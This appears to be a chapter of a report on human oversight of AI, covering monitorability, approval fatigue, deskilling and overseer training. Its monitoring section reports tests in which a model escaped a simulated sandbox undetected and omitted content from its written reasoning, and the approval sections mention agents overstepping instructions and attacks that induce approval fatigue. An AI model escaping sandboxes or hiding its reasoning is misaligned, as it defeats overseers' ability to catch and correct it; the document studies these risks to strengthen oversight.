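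Later that month, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

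Lean could not have revealed this weakness, because there was no faulty step. Recognizing it required knowing what makes a theory Yang–Mills theory and which conditions a different theory might also meet. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Judging credit is a matter of history and fairness, which takes another kind of knowledge.

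The experts still needed skill, but Lean changed where they had to apply it. Without it, they would have had to follow the whole argument and might have missed an error in the middle. Lean let them spend their time on the statement and its definitions instead, which is a much smaller task but requires at least as much knowledge. Five such experts were available for a famous problem. Nobody may have time to do the same for the hundreds of less famous theorems that OpenAI released, which makes it more tempting to treat a successful check as sufficient.

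Few other kinds of AI work have a tool like Lean. Software comes closest, because programmers can sometimes state exactly what a program should do and check that it does. They then face the same question about the specification as the committee did about the theorem. There is no formal statement of what makes a summary fair or a diagnosis wise, so a tool for that work can gather evidence but can't certify the conclusion.

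### When the evidence is missing

A critic or a quotation helps only if the overseer can access evidence of the fault. For AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, an important source of evidence has been the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. An overseer who reads there that an agent plans to delete a log can stop the agent. She might mistake the deletion for routine housekeeping if she saw only the action.

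The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls the underlying property monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In May, institute researchers who had interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* had predicted such a decline. According to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, some of the properties have weakened faster than they anticipated.

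One sign is that models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. The institute tested this with mathematics problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had only solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. If a model gives a wrong answer without written working, a mathematician can't look for the faulty step. She may still check the answer by solving the problem herself or asking for a formal proof, but neither method would tell her why an agent took a particular action.

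Models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers instruct them to, though they have trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they don't show how often this happens in normal use, but they do show that an overseer can't assume a page of harmless reasoning is complete.

A third test asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitoring program watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught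 nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. According to 凤凰网, the institute still considers monitoring useful.

These figures alone don't show whether the monitor lacked evidence or skill. Researchers could find out by giving the same records to experienced security analysts, first without the model's reasoning and then with it.

If the analysts did better than the monitor only once they had the reasoning, the limit would be the information ceiling. Neither training in reading AI reasoning nor a better display can help with reasoning that the model never writes down. The auditing team that could only exchange messages with its model was in a similar position. Organisations can collect other evidence, such as the network and security logs that already accompany AI monitors. Those logs don't depend on what the model writes, but they record what an agent did and rarely why.

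## What happens to oversight after months of routine work?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted no more than a few hours. An overseer who does the same job every day for months might improve with practice, or she might get worse because the AI now does much of the work that used to keep her skills sharp.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from industrial plants and aircraft to argue that automation makes operators worse at the work it leaves them. Automation removes the easy parts of the job and leaves operators the tasks designers couldn't automate. Operators also have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

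Taking over requires skill with the controls. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice over-corrects and the output swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a year watching a screen may perform like a novice when she takes over. She may then not know whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from her own clumsy adjustment.

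When something goes wrong, the operator has to diagnose it. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that automated plants still relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the plant's behavior. An emergency leaves no time for that, and the operator needs more skill than usual because something is already wrong. The most reliable systems give their operators the least practice, so Bainbridge concluded that these systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

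An automatic controller is also hard to monitor. A company installs it because it makes better decisions than people do, and then asks an operator to check those decisions. If the operator can't make them as well or as quickly, she can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge argued that skills fade without practice, but she drew on other people's studies and did not measure how fast this happens. The speed probably differs a lot between jobs.

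### Attention during a long session

Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 research, wrote that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A recent experiment found a similar decline in people supervising an AI agent. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session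 and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own files, because nothing they approved could harm them. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it chose the moment for the dangerous command. If some testers reached 50 requests because they clicked quickly from the start, part of the decline reflects differences between testers.

Testers may also miss dangerous commands late in a session because, after 50 harmless requests, they have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Researchers could separate this explanation from tiredness by showing some testers a dangerous command every ten requests. If those testers also caught fewer dangerous commands late in the session, tiredness would be the more likely cause.

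### When faults are rare

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how radiologists' readings change with the share of cancer cases. They used 758 mammograms from Swedish screening, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. The original radiologists had read these images among many more from healthy women. Three other radiologists later read the 758 as a single set, without knowing how many of the women had cancer. Six weeks after that, they read the set again with AI advice.

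| | Ordinary screening | Half with cancer, no AI | Half with cancer, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% |
| d′ | 2.43 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| c | +0.93 | −0.22 | +0.20 |

The last two rows follow from the formulas in the first section. In ordinary screening, radiologists needed much more evidence to recall a woman than they did in the set with many cancers, and they missed about twice the share of cancers.

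Much of this caution is sensible, since a low base rate calls for a stricter criterion. If about seven women in 1,000 have cancer, a programme that recalled a third of the healthy women would be unworkable.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. The later radiologists were different people and had no earlier images, biopsy history or reported symptoms, which may explain their lower d′. They also knew that no real woman would be called back for tests because of a false alarm. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues nevertheless think that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and adjusted without realising it.

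The AI then moved their criterion back. Its cut-off for flagging an image matched that of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and the readers became more reluctant to recall women once they saw its advice. They missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. Their d′ rose because they also raised far fewer false alarms. They always read with the AI second, so some of the change could have happened anyway, but the software's cut-off probably partly determined how much evidence the radiologists wanted before recalling a woman.

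These effects matter more as AI systems improve. Suppose an overseer misses 20% of faults when 50 in 1,000 outputs are faulty, and 40% when only five are. The number of faults she misses falls from ten to two, so the whole system is safer. But she now catches only three of the five faults, or 60%, and her employer would be wrong to assume that she still catches 80%.

### Losing a skill, and not gaining one

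Operators can miss faults because the faults are rare or because attention drifts, even when their skills are intact. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for signs of lost skill in 19 doctors, with an average of nearly 28 years of experience, who examine the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, their four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. The doctors used it on only some days.

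The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The confidence interval for the six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' sex and whether they were over 60.

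But the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If the additional patients were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

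Chance could also have exaggerated the drop, because an unusually high detection rate tends to fall back towards the average. One centre started at 39.7% and lost 12 points, while the two centres with the lowest starting rates lost less. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which was below the original rate, although the difference was not statistically significant. A change in the patients would easily explain this, as would a loss of skill larger than the AI's benefit.

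Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. That would be serious, but a doctor who searches less carefully without AI hasn't necessarily lost the ability to search. Three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for decades, so reduced effort seems at least as plausible as deskilling. Testing the same doctors on recorded examinations, with a strong incentive to find everything, would help distinguish the two.

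No study has clearly replicated the finding. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets the results as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order.

Novices face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers two programming tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant, which could write the entire solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (p = 0.01). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could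 be due to chance.

According to Anthropic, where the researchers worked, the gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. This is close to what an overseer of AI-written code has to do. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to fix them alone.

Scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four developers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%. Seven who only asked it about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, and two who had it write code and then asked questions about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because the developers chose their own approach, the ones who asked questions may simply have been more curious or more able.

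The developers took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have known months later. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) has field data on how people practise, but it relies on Shen and Tamkin's result for evidence that AI use causes worse learning, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Approving an agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents can spend much of their time answering permission requests. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to these requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and the company's August 2026 article reports 97%.

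A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. If 98 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfectly careful user will approve 98% of them. The experiment with the testers is better evidence, because Anthropic knew the command was dangerous. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, so they are evidently willing to object. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does, and they may reject many plans over taste.

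Many users have also reduced the number of requests they receive. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and about 48% had written a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. A check that constantly interrupts people can protect them less than a rarer one, because they turn it off.

Approvals given out of fatigue can mislead developers too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An agent that treated a user's hundredth quick approval as a sign of what she wanted could learn to take more risks on her behalf. Researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety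 Research Priorities* (2026).

People can approve fewer of an AI agent's actions and still oversee it. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that people give it more freedom as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt it more often. They may have learned to focus on moments when something looks wrong, but these figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

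In auto mode, Anthropic's solution, a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. This checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the testers' experiment. Anthropic was promoting the feature. It also did not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so we can't calculate their d′. An earlier version of the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, though the testers' results suggest that few people do.

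### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that extended use of AI erodes the attention, judgement and subject knowledge that people need to oversee an agent. This is a position paper with no new measurements, so the evidence for its claims varies.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| People approve most requests and stop examining them | Measured, mainly by a company that sells an agent |
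| People who rely on AI practise and learn less | Partly measured, in people who used AI to do a task |
| Overseeing an agent itself erodes the ability to oversee | Argued from the evidence for the first two claims |
| Careless approvals train agents to produce work that is easy to approve | Argued, though related effects have experimental support |
| The proposed remedies preserve good oversight over months | Argued, with short studies of some individual remedies |

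The fourth claim describes a feedback loop. A tired overseer approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the developer uses her approval as a training signal, the next version of the agent will write more confident summaries, which make it easier to approve plans without reading them. In Jiaxin Wen's experiment, described in the previous section, training on people's ratings made wrong answers more convincing. Nobody has shown the full loop in a deployed agent, with overseers getting worse each time the agent is retrained.

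Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups:

- Strategic friction makes people think before they approve, for example by recording their own view first.
- Decision design reserves human approval for actions that need judgement, and combines related actions into one review.
- Behavioural monitoring looks for signs of declining attention, such as faster reviews of more complex work.
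- Training and exercises include regular work without AI.
- Workload and scheduling measures include breaks and rotation between tasks.
- Role design gives oversight to people who know the subject, don't benefit from approving the work and have time to examine it.

These remedies can conflict. Friction adds work, and an overseer who already has too much to do may look for ways around it. Recording a judgement first had no overall benefit for the physicians who listened to heart sounds. Monitoring reviewers is a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A reviewer who knows that her employer tracks her speed can also leave each request open for longer without reading it.

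They answer the objection that better tools would be enough by arguing that explanations help only people who still have the attention to examine them, and that no interface can fix a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. This is fairly convincing. Their answer to the objection that people will adapt is weaker because it relies partly on personal accounts and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, neither of which measures how well anyone oversees an agent after a year.

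### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Boredom may weaken oversight even if skill survives. Bainbridge described an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She called such work very boring but very responsible, with no opportunity to acquire the abilities it requires.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they taught a statistics course in which 159 students could get help from an AI assistant. Each tutor had to review at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and comment on how it should have behaved. The researchers held workshops after six and twelve weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

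In the first workshop, tutors described the reviews as tiring, boring and repetitive. They didn't know whether their comments had any effect. One complained that the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students, not to oversee an AI.

In week nine, the researchers changed the interface. Tutors could now filter conversations, share interesting ones with colleagues, save them for later, send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it would give shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

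The filter and the sharing page were the most successful changes. Tutors could choose conversations that interested them, and several valued the contact with colleagues. Seven of the eight gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers how well they understood the task and its effects. Ratings for relationships with other people were less positive, with all but one tutor giving the same rating as before or a lower one.

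Tutors still couldn't see whether most of their comments mattered, because the researchers had changed the assistant only once. A better screen can't show the effect of a correction until the correction has changed something. The tutors also had no agreed standard for the assistant's behaviour. One tutor noticed that they had judged the same thing to be a problem in one conversation and the opposite in another. As with moderators who disagree about values, someone in charge has to choose the standard before an interface can display it.

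The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, but not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. It had no comparison group, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, near the end of a busy term. It provides good evidence about what made this job unpleasant, but only suggestive evidence about whether making the job more pleasant would improve oversight.

Some tutors enjoyed learning from the conversations they reviewed, but Faas and colleagues also point out a risk in this. A tutor who learns from the assistant what a good explanation looks like may become less able to notice when its explanations are poor.

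### What the interface lets people practise

An interface affects overseers' later skill as well as their current performance. Bainbridge noted that people remember information better if they have to think about its meaning, and wondered how much an operator would learn from a display that made everything easy to take in. Some students in the six-month DURESS study learned surprisingly little about the system behind their display.

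The interface also determines what overseers do all day. An overseer who only clicks "approve" or "reject" gets little practice at working out what is wrong. If she has to locate the fault on the screen, and later learns whether she was right, the same hours of work can maintain the skill she needs. This would also apply to the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, who all had the same assistant but practised different things with it.

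Filtering out faulty outputs before review gives reviewers less practice at catching them. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 outputs a day and 1% are faulty. In 220 working days she will meet 440 faults. If a new program removes 90% of the faults before she sees them, she will meet only 44, and they will tend to be the hardest to detect. She will need more skill but get a tenth of the practice. The filter may still be worth having because it stops so many faults, but her employer would have to replace the lost practice, for example with refresher exercises.

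Auto mode creates a similar situation. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. She may not have examined a command for months, and she is taking over a session in which the agent has repeatedly tried to do things that looked dangerous.

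## Which training makes people better at catching AI errors?

Employers who worry about overseers losing their skills can train them, but courses on AI can teach very different things. For example, someone who approves the actions of an AI agent that maintains a company's customer database can learn the subject, such as what a given command does to the records. She can also learn how the agent tends to fail, such as by reporting that all tests passed when it skipped two. She can learn to use her tools to read the log and undo a change. And she can learn how much suspicion justifies stopping the work.

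The first three should raise her sensitivity, because they give her more information to tell a faulty action from a sound one. Learning when to object mostly shifts her criterion. A course that only makes people suspicious will make them catch more faults but also reject more good work, so a fair test of training has to include sound cases. It also has to test what psychologists call transfer, which is success on faults that did not appear in the course, because an agent's next mistake will rarely exactly repeat its last.

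### Learning the subject

People who know a subject well tend to follow wrong advice about it less often, as the advanced residents did in the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. When an AI's label was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the others 76%. The two groups did about equally well on these questions without AI, so the tutors seem to have been better at resisting the label. Their advantage disappeared when the AI gave written reasoning.

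Tutors differ from the public in more than their knowledge of tutoring, so this doesn't show what a course would achieve. Airport security offers better evidence. Screeners can train by judging whether X-ray images of bags contain a prohibited item and learning at once whether they were right. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), Jason McCarley and colleagues had novices search such images for knives over five sessions. The novices became better at telling bags with knives from bags without. Eye tracking showed that they improved because they more often recognised a knife when they looked at it, not because they got better at moving their eyes to the right place. Their performance dropped when the researchers introduced unfamiliar knives.

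Saskia Koller and colleagues (2008) found larger benefits among working screeners who trained regularly with a program that adapted to each person's weaknesses. The improvement extended to weapons that were not in the training set but looked like ones that were. Training on examples therefore transfers to similar cases, and a varied set of examples should help people with a wider range of new cases than many repetitions of a few.

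Reviewers of AI work often have a different problem, which is deciding what counts as a fault. The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues noticed that they had judged the same behaviour in opposite ways. Frame-of-reference training, which employers developed for people who rate job performance, addresses this. Trainees study examples of each score on a scale, rate some new cases, and compare their ratings and reasons with those of experts. David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt's 1994 review found that the training improved the accuracy of ratings by 0.83 standard deviations on average, and a larger review by Sylvia Roch and colleagues in 2012 put the gain at 0.50. Both are substantial effects for a short course, though raters in these experiments usually took the test soon after training.

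An older kind of course taught raters to avoid certain mistakes, such as giving everyone high marks. John Bernardin and Earl Pence reported in 1980 that this made ratings less accurate. Trainees had learned to avoid ratings that looked suspicious, even when the people they were rating deserved high marks. Teaching overseers to "watch out for automation bias" could easily have the same effect.

### Meeting failures in training

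In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey published the best-known experiment on teaching people how a machine fails. Twenty-four participants supervised a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. They could check each diagnosis against the system's readings. Both groups were told that the aid might make mistakes, and one group also experienced some of its mistakes during training. That group later checked more of the relevant readings than the other group did before accepting a diagnosis.

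The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. The effect was also narrow, according to *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), which summarises an earlier conference report of the work. People who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully, but when the aid reported no fault, they checked the system no more than the others did.

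Bahner and colleagues then tested the reverse. Engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, again with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check. For half of the students, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults in training. In the main session, it failed to report two faults and misdiagnosed a third.

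| Share of participants who made the error | Only warned | Met silent failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Experience of silent failures greatly reduced the first error but had no effect on the last. The percentages are rough because the analysis included only 23 people, but the difference between 80% and 18% is unlikely to be due to chance. An overseer who has practised catching an agent's harmful commands may therefore be no better prepared for a false report of success. Trainers need to list the ways the AI and its monitor can fail and include each one in the training.

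The second row of the table shows that people who had only been warned did almost as well as the others after a single real failure, presumably because they had seen the system go wrong. The benefit of exposing people to failures in training is that the first one happens where it can't hurt anyone.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied how long receiving a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid affects people. Their 88 engineering students first spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test, so all of them had the necessary subject knowledge. Half then received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the beginning of the main session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not received one before.

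Among those who worked for two hours, people who saw the aid fail early gradually regained trust in it but kept checking it. They looked at 97% of the necessary readings, while the others looked at 92%. This suggests that people can regain trust in a machine and still keep checking it, though two hours is too short to show whether the habit would last in a job.

More checking would not have prevented every error. Of the eleven people who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of the five could not correctly report what they had just looked at. For example, some remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it was much too low. An employer who monitored only whether overseers opened the readings would have concluded that these people had checked properly.

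*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, states that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is true if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a drop from nine errors to two is still valuable. However, the experiments were small, came from one research group and tested engineering students on closely related versions of one simulation.

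### Lessons about AI in general

Many organisations offer courses in "AI literacy", which are much broader than practice with failures. People typically learn how language models work, that the models can make things up, and that they should check the models' answers.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested brief AI literacy training on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. A randomly chosen half read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The others read only a general introduction. Each student then solved eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, four of which were wrong. The last two rows of the table use the formulas in the first section, counting each rejected wrong recommendation as a hit.

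| | Introduction only | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 19% | 37% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | +0.51 | +0.15 |

Students who read the text rejected more good advice and more bad advice, but only the increase in rejected good advice was statistically significant. The text made them more willing to object but no better at telling good advice from bad. The lower d′ could be due to chance in a sample this small. Students who read the text still reported knowing more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

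The puzzles also show that suspecting an error is often not enough to correct it. Of the 69 times students rejected a wrong recommendation, they solved the puzzle only 22 times, even though the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options. Such vague doubts might still be useful to an overseer who can only stop an AI system, but one who has to correct its work needs to know the subject.

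Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which a brief warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data reduced over-reliance. The warning gave people a way to tell which advice to doubt. Puppart and Aru also cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel (2023) that reduced both kinds of error, so general lessons can work. Participants in the Estonian study read for a little over four minutes on average, so it isn't a fair test of a serious course.

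*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour programme on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six invented cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

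Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73%, compared with 85% for those with sound ones, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If scores on the three sound cases were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each flawed case. The trial shows that flawed recommendations still substantially reduced doctors' accuracy after 20 hours of instruction. It doesn't show that the course was useless, because every doctor had taken it and untrained doctors might have lost more, say 40 points.

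One difficulty for any such course is that people may not notice when advice has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students who had not started clinical placements ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could therefore tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether their answers had improved.

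### Knowing more and feeling surer

People with more AI literacy can also be overconfident. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had them use ChatGPT on each one. They scored about three points higher than people in an earlier study who had no AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. In a second experiment, people still overestimated their scores when offered money for accurate estimates.

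*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who tried to recognise AI-generated videos. Those who rated their AI literacy higher did perform better, but they also overestimated their performance more. These are correlations, so we can't conclude that lessons cause overconfidence. People who are already confident may also rate their AI literacy higher.

AI literacy questionnaires are a poor way to choose overseers or judge a course. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found no correlation between computer science students' AI literacy and how they relied on AI advice. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), literacy predicted how critically students engaged with AI, but not how much they used it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a role-playing exercise about how developers train language models.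 The exercise raised participants' overall literacy scores, especially on knowledge of data, but it did not raise their ratings of their ability to recognise when an AI is trying to persuade them, a skill overseers need.

### Practice with the tools

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that giving doctors a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses. Lack of practice with the model is one possible reason. All 60 doctors in a follow-up trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had received training in language models, so the trial could not measure what the training added.

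A more useful comparison comes from a French school, where Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026). The workshop briefly explained how language models produce wrong answers and had pupils practise in small groups. They received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, evaluated the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. None resembled the workshop problems, so the exercise tested whether the training transferred. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

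| | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a poor prompt | 33% | 49% |
| Rejected a good prompt | 21% | 26% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 28% | 59% |

Unlike in the Estonian study, most of the extra rejections were of poor prompts. The d′ for prompts rose from about 0.38 to 0.62, although the difference between the effects on good and poor prompts was not statistically significant. The workshop pupils also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

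Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The two-day delay before the test was also short. Still, the workshop probably did better than four minutes of reading because it gave pupils two hours of practice at the task they would later have to do.

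A better interface can help even people who have already been trained. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light will be least helpful when all the models make the same mistake, so overseers would also need to practise for those cases.

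### How much suspicion is enough

The simplest way to teach people when to object to an AI's advice is to tell them to be sceptical. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested this in two experiments in which people classified images with advice from an AI that got worse over time. The instruction did not improve performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an article by TRR 318, the German research centre where they work.

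*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) shows a drawback of resisting AI advice in general. Non-experts judging art got 51% of a set of questions right on their own and 34% after misleading AI advice. The people who did best on those questions tended to do worse on the 19 questions where the advice was correct (a correlation of −0.42). An employer who selected or trained people only to resist bad advice could get a team that also ignores good advice.

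Making people care more is not enough either. In an experiment described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people answered 27% of some difficult questions correctly without AI and 9% with a model that was usually wrong on them. Paying them for correct answers raised accuracy with the model to 16%, which recovered less than half of the loss.

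Calibration training is more promising. A person is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers she calls 80% certain are right. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. Participants stated how sure they were of each answer and received detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

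Better calibration ought to help overseers, because someone who knows how reliable she is can weigh her own judgment against the AI's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises a study by Ma and colleagues in which people with better-calibrated confidence relied on AI more sensibly, and another by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overrated themselves rejected good advice. But overseers also need feedback on the AI's accuracy. The physicians who listened to heart sounds had an outdated figure for it, and knowing their own abilities better would not have corrected that.

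### Why feedback is scarce

In X-ray training, frame-of-reference training and calibration training, people learn whether they were right, but overseers seldom do in their ordinary work. Suppose an overseer reviews 2,000 agent actions a month, and 20 of them (1%) are faulty. She stops 12 of the faulty actions and misses 8. She also stops 99 (5%) of the sound ones. The people waiting for the work will usually complain about an unnecessary stop, so she hears about most of those 99. If one in four missed faults is discovered and traced back to her, she hears about 2 of the 8.

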